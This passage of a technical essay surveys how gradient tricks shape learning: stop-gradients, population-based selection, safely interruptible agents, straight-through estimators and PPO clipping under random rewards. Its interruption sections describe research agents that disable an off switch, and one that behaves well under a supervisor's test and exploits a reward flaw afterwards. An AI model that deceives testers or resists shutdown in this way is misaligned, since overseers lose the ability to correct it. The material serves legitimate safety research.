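
which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The stop-gradient update moves p towards f(p). If p starts below 0.6 it falls to 0.1, and if it starts above 0.6 it rises to 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 repels nearby forecasts because the slope of f there is above 1. An initial forecast of 0.61 therefore ends in a self-fulfilling prediction that a run is 90% likely, and one of 0.59 ends with a bank that is probably safe. The update gives no weight to the difference between these outcomes.

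Full optimization does worse here. Forecasting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected squared error. That forecast makes a run 94.6% likely, so its expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence. Among oracles that can influence what they predict, they prefer those trained with a stop-gradient, because their reports are accurate and training does not choose between fixed points by score. They warn that the search for a fixed point can still have bad effects on the world, and that a trained model may pursue something other than what training rewarded. They also show that a market can have much the same effect as a stop-gradient. If the market's forecast is an average over many traders, each with little weight, no trader gains much by trying to change the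 event, and the equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point.

### An outer loop that restores the incentive

In addition to taking gradient steps, developers often compare several versions of a model and keep the ones that perform best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what happens when the gradient steps do not account for the model's influence on its data but the selection does. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in the data that a learner's own behavior causes. An incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the learner does not learn to act on it.

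In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more now but costs 1 at the next step. The agent trains by REINFORCE with γ = 0, so its update counts only the current reward, and the experimenters want it to defect. (Defection represents the harmless behavior here, because it means ignoring one's influence on the future.)

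Let d be the probability of defecting. If the previous move is fixed, the expected reward increases with d at a rate of ½, so the inner update raises d. But an agent that keeps d constant earns −d/2 per step on average, because its own choices determine the previous moves. The inner update and a comparison between whole agents therefore favor opposite behavior, even though both use the same one-step reward.

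The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the learning rates. It ranked agents by their reward on the last step of the interval. The agents almost never learned to cooperate without this outer loop but often did with it, especially in large populations with short intervals.

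In a second test, a model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best guesses were 0. However, a guess above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a guess raised the expected squared error at the current step by at least 0.25 but lowered the error later. Models trained with plain gradient descent did not learn to do this, but many trained with population-based training did.

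Agents cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so the outer loop's longer horizon does not fully explain why it favors influence. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also relies on a correlation between successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated just before, so it is probably collecting the benefit. Their control experiments support both explanations. When they used REINFORCE as the outer loop, with the total reward over an interval as its objective, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step.

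The correlation can matter without an outer loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with γ = 0. It averaged the rewards for each action regardless of the previous move. An agent that keeps defecting mostly receives −½ for defecting, and one that keeps cooperating mostly receives 0 for cooperating, so the estimates can rank cooperating higher even though defecting is better after either move. This result required a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, and without them the agent always learned to defect.

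As a remedy, Krueger's team proposed context swapping, which trains several agents in separate copies of the environment and moves each agent to another copy after every step. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to the next agent in that copy, which raises a competitor's score in the selection. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, though with 10 agents and selection at every step it remained as high as 20%. With context swapping, Q-learning also no longer mostly cooperated in any run.

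Context swapping failed in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks. Accuracy rose faster than without selection, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. Recommenders under selection might cause more change simply because they learn sooner, but when recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, selection was still associated with more change above 60% accuracy, though not below it. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change, perhaps because the copies of the environment drifted apart and came to need different recommendations.

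The simulation is crude, and its designers built the feedback into it, so it shows that selection can amplify such feedback but not how large the effect is on real platforms. The mechanism does not depend on population-based training. A company also selects for influence on users if it trains recommenders on logged clicks, with no gradient through users' future behavior, and then keeps whichever version has the best live results.

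### Learning from interruptions

People who supervise an agent also affect its training data when they stop it or override its actions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the robot earns 0. If the robot learns from these shutdowns as part of its task, it may stay indoors, even though its designers want it to fetch boxes.

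Whether it does so depends on the target of its update. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both learn Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s. Their targets are

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

If a human forces the next action, Sarsa's target uses the value of that action, while Q-learning's target still uses the value of the best action, as though nobody would intervene.

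Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two states and γ = ½. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and the agent stays there. Action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, where a again earns 1 but an interruption can force b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, the value of always choosing a is 2 and the value of always choosing b is 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time, the value of always choosing a falls below 1.75. Q-learning still learns to choose a, but Sarsa learns to choose b and so never enters the state where a human could interrupt it.

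Sarsa also ignores interruptions if the program draws the target's a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and this modified Sarsa converge to the behavior that would be best without interruptions. The proofs assume a finite environment with a separate value for each state and action. Interruptions must also fail often enough for the agent to keep exploring, although their probability can approach 1 over time. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can have the same property.

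*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, and included such a search method. In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, completing the task earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's action in reality with "abort", which earns −3.

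They trained four algorithms on this task, 100 times each, and any given algorithm ended in the same behavior every time. They also used two grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable a switch that lets a supervisor stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

| Algorithm | Where it works | In simulation | In reality | Usual reward | Disables switch | Drinks whisky |
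|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, with a′ drawn from its own policy | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, with a′ as carried out | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 3 | Yes | No |

Q-learning keeps trying to exploit the flaw in reality because, when the supervisor steps in, the program records the −3 penalty against "abort", the action that was executed. The value of exploiting changes only when the agent succeeds in exploiting the flaw, and the reward is then 3. Sarsa with executed actions has the same problem once it is in reality, but its estimate for entering reality includes the aborts that usually follow, so it stays in the simulation.

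The evolution strategy tries whole policies and keeps changes that raise the total reward. It does not divide the reward among actions, so its updates reflect all of a policy's effects, including those on the supervisor. It found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well during testing and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure may be preferable, because the supervisor keeps catching the agent, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

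The experiment did not include REINFORCE, but we can work out what would happen with it. REINFORCE credits an episode's reward to the actions in that episode. The supervisor's test run is not part of the episode, so the program computes no gradient for the action in the test, even though that action decides what happens next. When the agent itself works in the simulation, exploiting earns more reward than completing. An agent trained with REINFORCE should therefore learn to exploit there, be aborted whenever it enters reality, and end up staying in the simulation. If the program also logged the test run and credited its action with the eventual reward, the update would include the missing part of the gradient, and the agent could learn to deceive the supervisor.

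Earlier researchers had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether a method learns about the policy it is following. Both versions of Sarsa do, but only one takes interventions into account, so the action used in the target explains the difference better.

In the grid worlds, the algorithms that ignored the supervisor's changes to their actions left the off switch alone, but they also ignored the whisky's effect on their later actions, so they drank it. A designer can make Q-learning avoid the whisky by recording the action the agent chose rather than the random one that followed, so that the whisky's effect counts as part of the environment. For the off switch, the program should instead record the action the supervisor imposed.

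## Straight-through estimators and rounded weights

Engineers round a network's weights to save memory and computation, which is called quantization. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take at most 16 different values. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so programmers replace it with one they make up, whereas a stop-gradient removes part of the true derivative.

The graph of round(w) is a staircase. Moving w from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves round(w) at 0, so the derivative there is zero. At the jumps, such as w = 0.5, the derivative doesn't exist. By the chain rule, any loss that depends on w only through round(w) also has zero gradient between jumps, so gradient descent never moves w.

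The straight-through estimator treats rounding as if its derivative were 1. With sg for the stop-gradient, it takes one line of code:

q = w + sg(round(w) − w)

The value of q is round(w), because the two w's cancel. Its derivative with respect to w is 1, because the program treats the second term as a constant. The program therefore computes the gradient at the rounded weight but applies the step to the unrounded one, called the latent weight. Small steps add up in the latent weight until it rounds to a different value.

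Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They used it for neurons that randomly output 0 or 1. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, their network's error rate was 1.39% with the straight-through estimator and 1.89% with an unbiased estimator related to REINFORCE.

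The other main use is learning discrete codes. A VQ-VAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder) compresses an image or a sound into entries from a learned list of vectors. An encoder outputs a vector z, the program replaces it with the nearest entry e, and a decoder reconstructs the input from e. Choosing the nearest entry has the same zero derivative as rounding, so the program passes z + sg(e − z) to the decoder, and the encoder receives the gradient computed at e. The entry receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the standard method adds a separate loss term that pulls e towards z.

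### A weight that never settles

Suppose a program fits round(w) to a target of 0.3, with the loss

L(w) = (round(w) − 0.3)²

The loss is 0.09 when w rounds to 0 and 0.49 when it rounds to 1, so 0 is the best rounded value. The straight-through derivative is 2(round(w) − 0.3), which is −0.6 when w rounds to 0 and 1.4 when it rounds to 1. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.03 whenever it is below 0.5 and falls by 0.07 whenever it is above. From 0.495 it goes to

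0.525, 0.455, 0.485, 0.515, 0.445, 0.475, 0.505, 0.435, 0.465, 0.495

and then repeats these ten values forever. Three of the ten round to 1, so the rounded weight averages exactly 0.3. This has to happen if w stays within a bounded range, because the rises and falls must then balance, and they balance only when the average of round(w) equals the target. A smaller step size makes the swings smaller but leaves the 30% unchanged.

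The rounded weight matches the target on average, but at any one step it is either 0 or 1. The loss therefore averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, more than twice the 0.09 it would be if the weight stayed at 0. If training stops at an arbitrary step, there is a 30% chance that the weight ends at 1, the worse value.

This update has an effective objective, a V-shaped function of w with slope −0.6 below 0.5 and slope 1.4 above. Its minimum is at 0.5, where the written loss jumps. With two weights, there is usually no effective objective. Suppose the loss is (round(a) + round(b) − 1)² and a stays below 0.5. If an effective objective existed, raising a by 0.1 while b rounds to 0 would lower it by 0.2. Lowering a by 0.1 while b rounds to 1 would not change it, and the changes from moving b up and back down would cancel. Both weights would return to their starting values with the objective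 0.2 lower, which is impossible for a function of the weights.

Bengio and colleagues called the estimator biased but said it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons. With the same target, a neuron that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0. The straight-through derivative averages 2(p − 0.3), so training leads to p = 0.3 instead. When p is below 0.3, the derivative has the wrong sign, so the claim about signs does not hold for every loss.

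Two analyses from 2025 found the same pattern with many weights. Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, studied linear regression as the number of weights goes to infinity. The error on new data first stays on a plateau and then drops sharply, at a time that depends on the range of the rounded values. When all the true weights are equal and the step size is very small, rounding the weights adds an error proportional to

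Δ²p(1 − p)

where Δ is the distance between neighboring rounded values and p is how far the ideal weight lies between two of them, as a fraction. In the example above, Δ = 1 and p = 0.3, which gives 0.21 again. Reducing the step size further does not remove this error.

Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, studied a two-layer network whose first-layer weights and activations (the outputs of its neurons) each take only two values. The data come from a network of the same kind, with random Gaussian inputs of dimension n. With on the order of n² examples, the binary weights averaged over training come close to the true ones, and rounding that average recovers them exactly. For the current weights, rather than their average, the paper guarantees only that they reach the true values repeatedly, and this guarantee requires on the order of n⁴ examples. If the labels contain noise,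 the weights may also leave the true values repeatedly. The guarantees failed in experiments with some non-Gaussian inputs, although normalizing the data helped.

### Oscillation in trained networks

Training with rounding in the forward pass is called quantization-aware training. *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis et al., 2022) analyzes a one-weight regression like the one above and reports the same behavior in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier. With 3-bit weights, about 5% were still oscillating at the end of training on ImageNet, and many latent weights lay right at the boundary between two rounded values.

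Part of the harm came indirectly, through batch normalization, which keeps running averages of each layer's outputs for use after training. These averages are wrong if the weights keep jumping. Recomputing them with the final weights raised accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5%.

The remaining harm came from the weights themselves, because training had stopped at a worse combination of rounded values than one nearby. When Nagel and colleagues searched for the best combination for the oscillating weights, training loss fell from 1.357 to 1.307 and accuracy rose to 70.1%.

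They proposed two remedies. One is to freeze any weight that oscillates too often, at the rounded value it has taken most. In the worked example, the running average of 0.3 rounds to 0, so freezing would choose the better value. The other remedy, dampening, adds a penalty λ(w − sg(round(w)))² that pulls each latent weight towards its current rounded value. In the example the total derivative becomes

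2(round(w) − 0.3) + 2λ(w − round(w))

At λ = 1 the rounded terms cancel, leaving a gradient of 2(w − 0.3), so w settles at 0.3, which rounds to 0. At λ = 2 there are two resting points, 0.15 and 0.65, so a weight that starts above 0.5 settles at 0.65 and still rounds to 1, the worse value. This matches a result from MobileNetV2, where a strong constant penalty almost eliminated oscillation but lowered accuracy to 68.6%. Increasing the penalty gradually gave 70.4%, and freezing gave 70.3% with almost no extra computation.

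Weights trained with the straight-through estimator do not always oscillate. The weight in the worked example does because the derivative is nonzero at both rounded values. Suppose instead that the loss is zero between −0.6 and 0.6 and equals 5(|q| − 0.6)² outside that range, where q is the weight the model uses. Ordinary training may stop at 0.55, where the loss and its gradient are both zero, but rounding that weight afterwards gives 1 and a loss of 0.8. At the same latent weight, the straight-through estimator uses the derivative at 1, which is 4. One step of size 0.05 moves the latent weight to 0.35, which rounds to 0. The derivative there is zero, so the weight stops moving.

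Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, argue that this is why quantization-aware training often recovers accuracy lost by rounding a finished model. They prove that, in a simplified loss landscape, the rounded weights return to the low-loss region in finite time, and their experiments on vision and language models are consistent with this explanation. They consider the mismatch between the forward and backward passes useful because the gradient at the unrounded weights contains no information about the damage from rounding.

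### Choosing the substitute derivative

The made-up derivative need not be 1. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, compared three choices for networks that round their activations and keep ordinary weights:

- identity: 1 everywhere
- ReLU: 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise
- clipped ReLU: 1 only between 0 and an upper limit

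The theory concerns a two-layer network with activations of 0 or 1 and random Gaussian inputs. The loss on any single example is flat in the first-layer weights, but the population loss (the average over all possible inputs) is not. A small change in the weights flips the activation for a small fraction of inputs, so the average changes smoothly and usually has a useful gradient.

Yin and colleagues proved that the average update with either form of ReLU never points against this gradient. With small enough steps, the population loss falls throughout, and training converges to a minimum or a saddle point, provided the first-layer weights do not shrink to zero. The update with the identity also points in a broadly correct direction in most places. But it isn't zero at certain poor local minima, so training cannot settle there, and the loss starts to rise close to them.

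In image classifiers the choice mattered most for the deepest network. The table gives accuracy after training:

| Network and activation precision | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 4-bit | 98.98% | 99.32% | 99.24% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit | 90.19% | 92.01% | 92.08% |
| ResNet-20, 4-bit | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |
| ResNet-20, 2-bit | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |

To check that instability was the cause, they took the good 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions found with the two ReLU versions and continued training with the identity. Even with a step size of only 0.00001, the loss rose substantially within 20 epochs, and training ended at a much worse solution. This result goes beyond the theorem, which predicts instability only at poor minima; in the two-layer model, the identity's update is zero at the best solution.

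For rounded weights, the choice matters much less. Researchers have proposed many substitutes that follow the staircase more closely than a constant 1 does, but Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, proved that most of them train almost identically to the original. Let g(w) be the custom derivative, which is positive and repeats on every stair. A gradient step then changes w by −ηg(w)G, where G is the gradient at the rounded weight. Now measure the latent weight on a stretched scale:

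M(w) = b + α∫ds/g(s), integrating from b to w

where b is a boundary between stairs and α is a constant that keeps every stair the same length. M changes at the rate α/g(w), so g cancels, and for small steps M(w) changes by about −αηG. That is the plain straight-through update with step size αη. Since M leaves the boundaries in place, both versions of the weight cross them at nearly the same time, and the rounded networks stay nearly the same.

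With plain gradient descent, training with a custom estimator is equivalent to training with the straight-through estimator using a different step size and different starting weights. With Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, the two are equivalent without these adjustments. Both results hold only when the steps are small.

In a small digit classifier with 2-bit weights, trained by gradient descent with momentum, 98.3% of the rounded weights agreed at the end of training. Changing the step size by 1% had a similar effect, leaving 98.7% in agreement. In ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, only 68.9% agreed, compared with 75.6% when the step size changed by 1%. Accuracy on held-out images differed by about one percentage point. "Almost identically" is therefore a fair description of the small network, but in the large one small differences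 grow during training.

The theorem covers only weights, so it does not contradict the results for ResNet-20. A weight's substitute derivative rescales that weight's own steps, but an activation's substitute derivative also determines how much each training example contributes to the update, so it can change the update's direction.

### Four-bit language models

The straight-through estimator is still the most widely used method for quantization-aware training, according to *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026). Developers now also use it to train language models from scratch with 4-bit arithmetic. Wang, Wang and colleagues did so for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model design (*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, 2026). In the 4-bit format they used, each block of weights shares one scale, which creates a second source of oscillation. When the largest weight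 in a block changes, the scale can change too, and other weights may then round to different values even though they haven't changed themselves.

Their remedy, adapted from *TetraJet-v2* (2025), compares the total distance each rounded weight and its latent weight move over 200 steps. If the rounded weight moves more than four times as far, the program sets the latent weight to its current rounded value. In the worked example, the rounded weight moves 6 units every ten steps and the latent weight 0.42, a ratio of about 14. Unlike freezing, this reset can pick the less frequent value, but it leaves the weight free to move.

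After 16,128 steps, the loss on held-out text was 3.3418 without the remedy and 3.3350 with it, compared with 3.3283 for ordinary 16-bit training. The remedy closed about half the gap and cut the extra training needed to reach a loss of 3.34 from 20% to 5%.

Wang and colleagues also tried a custom derivative. It made individual operations more accurate but did not improve the trained model, which is what Schoenbauer's result would suggest for an Adam-type optimizer. Whether a custom derivative helps at lower precision is still an open question. *StableQAT* (2026) attributes unstable training at very low bit widths to the mismatch between rounding and its substitute derivative.

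These experiments all measure loss, accuracy or convergence, and none tests whether the straight-through estimator changes the goals a model acquires. The two ResNet-50 models had similar accuracy but differed in almost a third of their rounded weights, so similar accuracy does not rule out such a change. But changing the step size by 1% altered almost a quarter of the rounded weights, so a difference this large is not evidence that the estimator favors any particular kind of behavior.

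## PPO clipping and the random-reward experiments

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, sets a nonzero derivative to zero under certain conditions. The straight-through estimator does the reverse, supplying a derivative where the true one is zero. Many developers use PPO or one of its variants to train language models to reason. Researchers have studied the effect of zeroing these derivatives by training models on random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are good.

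### The clipped objective

Generating responses with a large language model is expensive, so programs usually take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the current policy π is no longer the policy π_old that produced the samples. The importance ratio corrects for this. For each token, given the text before it,

ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose a token, that token is half as common in the batch as it would be under the current policy, and a weight of ρ = 2 corrects for this. The program could then maximize the average of ρA, where the advantage A is how much better the response scored than a baseline. The gradient of ρA is ρA∇log π, which is the ordinary policy gradient when ρ = 1.

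Ratios far from 1 make the updates unreliable, so PPO instead maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.2. If A is positive, this expression equals A·min(ρ, 1 + ε). If A is negative, it equals A·max(ρ, 1 − ε). Leaving aside tokens with A = 0, a token's gradient is therefore zero in exactly two cases:

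- A is positive and ρ is above 1 + ε
- A is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε

In every other case the gradient is the same as without the clip. For example, a token with a positive advantage keeps its full gradient when its ratio has fallen below 1 − ε, so the clip never blocks a step back towards the old policy. When the clip applies, it only removes that token's contribution to the gradient and doesn't pull the policy back, so updates from other tokens or the optimizer's momentum can still move the ratio further from 1.

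On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect, so a program that takes only one step per batch never clips anything, even though the clip appears in its written loss. With more steps, the updates follow the gradient of the clipped formula for that batch. But π_old changes with each new batch, which changes the formula, and the whole sequence of updates is not guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

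The limits on a token's probability depend on where it started. With ε = 0.2 they are:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08 |

Clipping stops positive updates to the rare token once its probability has risen by 0.4 percentage points. It never stops them for the common token, because that token's upper limit is 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. The same is true of any token that starts with a probability above 1/(1 + ε), or about 83%.

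### Why random rewards are a useful test

Suppose a program gives each response a reward of 1 or 0 by flipping a coin. Every policy then has an expected reward of ½, so the objective J is constant and its gradient is zero everywhere. If training still changes the model in a consistent direction, the training procedure must be causing the change.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a PPO variant that samples several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Random rewards shouldn't help a model just because most of its answers are right. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so rewarding some answers means penalizing others, and most of the answers in both sets would be right.

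Positive and negative advantages cancel on average without the clip, but with it they cancel only while ρ is between the limits. Above 1 + ε only the negative updates remain, and below 1 − ε only the positive ones do, so on average the clip pushes a token's probability back into the allowed range. A token whose probability starts at 0.9 can never rise far enough to be pushed down this way. Shao and colleagues proposed that this asymmetry makes a model do more of what it already tends to do.

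A policy with two actions shows how this can happen. The common action has probability σ(θ) = 0.9 and the rare one has 0.1. Suppose one random step has moved θ up or down by 0.3, with equal chance, and a second step uses another sample from the old policy, with an advantage equally likely to be +1 or −1. The common action's probability is now 0.924 or 0.870, well within the clip limits, but the rare action's probability ratio is 0.76 or 1.30, outside them in both cases. If θ moved up, the clip removes the rare action's negative updates, and its positive updates lower θ by an average of 0.035 times the step size. If θ moved down, the clip removes the positive updates, and the negative ones raise θ by an average of 0.057 times the step size. Averaged over both cases, θ rises by about 0.011 times the step size, which makes the common action more likely. Without the clip, the average change in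 θ would be zero.

Even then, action probabilities can change on average when the average gradient is zero. In this example, the first step moves θ symmetrically, but the common action's average probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897 because σ is curved. Single runs can also drift far by chance, so attributing a change to the clip requires comparing many runs with and without it.

### Large gains from rewards with no information

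Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built for mathematics. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, which was 49.4% before training. After 300 steps it had risen by these amounts:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
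| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses also raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. When no response earned a reward, all the advantages were zero and the model did not change.

Much of the improvement accompanied a shift toward answers containing Python code. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code. The model could not run the code and made up its output, but these answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Two further experiments suggest that using code itself helps. When the researchers made every answer begin with a sentence about using Python, accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training. When they rewarded only answers that contained the word "python", accuracy rose by at least as much.

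Random rewards gave little or no benefit to models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and made some worse. Most of these models never wrote code. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its plain-language answers. These results fit the idea that clipping strengthens a model's existing habits, because random rewards should then help only models whose habits are good.

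### Is clipping the cause?

To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the clip from the code in some runs. In others, they changed the batch size in one of two ways to leave one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and the clip had no effect. Accuracy rose consistently across random seeds with clipping, but did not improve meaningfully on average without it. The runs with the clip removed were erratic, however, and some still reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. The comparison is good evidence that clipping made the gains more reliable in this setup, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* called the mechanism a conjecture. The ICML 2026 version presents clipping bias as the explanation and adds that the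 gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model on random rewards with four algorithms: RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO. RLOO is REINFORCE with a baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, which it subtracts without changing the expected gradient. REBEL fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward, and approximates another principled form of the policy gradient. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, although both improved the model when the rewards were correct. Accuracy changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and with GRPO it rose for one seed and fell for another. In a separate problem with two equally good actions, GRPO, unlike REINFORCE, drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start.

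That last result agrees with the two-action calculation above. The language model experiments show that the choice of algorithm matters, but RLOO and GRPO differ in more than the clip, since GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, for instance. If the direction depends on the seed, the procedure is amplifying noise at least as much as pushing towards better answers.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree with Shao's team and conclude that clipping cannot account for the gains. They used the same model, training problems, learning rate and clip limits, and changed only whether clipping was applied. The clip was active for at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose in runs without clipping, from about 64% to 70% on average, and could fall in runs with it.

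The bound used to argue that clipping didn't cause the gains under random rewards doesn't rule clipping out. It shows that, for typical settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large on average as the correction from the upper clip, but it ignores signs. Under random rewards, the unclipped part pushes in a random direction at each update, so its effects partly cancel. After n updates, random pushes of size 17 add up to about 17√n, while pushes of size 1 in a constant direction add up to n, which is larger once n exceeds 289. The runs make more updates than that. However, not all of the clip's correction points the same way, so this calculation doesn't show that clipping caused the gains.

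Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to models that are already strong. If n_c of the G responses to a prompt are correct, correct rewards would give those responses a total advantage of n_c(G − n_c)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce that total by the same amount on average. For a group of 16, the average reduction is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the correct responses are left with an average advantage of zero however strong the model is.

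### What the benchmark measured

The two teams used the same model but different prompts, and their starting accuracies differed by about 15 points. Shao's team had found that accuracy before training depended heavily on the prompt. A block of meaningless placeholder text raised it from 49.4% to 68.8%. Their run with random rewards ended at 70.8%, and Chen's runs without clipping ended at about 70%. Much of the disagreement about the size of the gain therefore comes from the different starting accuracies. Training on random rewards may mostly have recovered performance that the original prompt suppressed.

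Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the untrained model did much better without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level. They also suspected that the model had already seen the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both rates were 0% on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems.

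They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Shao's team had similarly found that most of the benefit from uninformative rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues think memorized answers already have high probability, so clipping makes the model produce them more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searched Qwen models for circuits that retrieve memorized answers, but it counted a question as leaked if the model's answer changed from wrong to right during training, which partly assumes the conclusion.

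Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also helped a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, raising the Llama model's accuracy from 66% to 74%. Random rewards did not help the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too. These results show that the effect isn't limited to the Qwen family and that contamination isn't enough to produce it. The effect may still require contamination, because Chen's team report that the Llama model's base model and teacher also show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The arithmetic test also leaves some doubt, because its problems differ from MATH-500 in kind and difficulty as well as novelty.

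None of these experiments varied only the clipping, over many seeds, on problems the model could not have seen, so how much clipping contributed to the accuracy gains remains unsettled. There is much stronger evidence that clipping makes a model's choices more concentrated.

### Clipping and entropy

Entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It is zero when the policy always picks the same token. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward experiments, entropy fell during training with the clip and rose without it.

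Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of the two limits. In the two-action example, the lower limit blocked further reductions in the rare action's probability. This lowered θ by 0.035 times the step size and so raised entropy. The upper limit blocked increases in that probability, which raised θ by 0.057 times the step size and lowered entropy. With equal limits of 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards and equal limits of 0.2.

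The direction of clipping's effect on entropy depends on the policy making one choice much more likely than the others. Park and colleagues prove the direction for a simplified model in which one token has nearly all the probability. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, some token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. In a newly initialized network, whose output probabilities are almost uniform, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

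Their most controlled experiment used real rewards. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and the optimizer's internal state, then gave each copy the same second update with a different clip setting. The lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0005, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0016. Only the clip setting differed between the copies, so it must have caused these differences in entropy, but the experiment covers only a single update.

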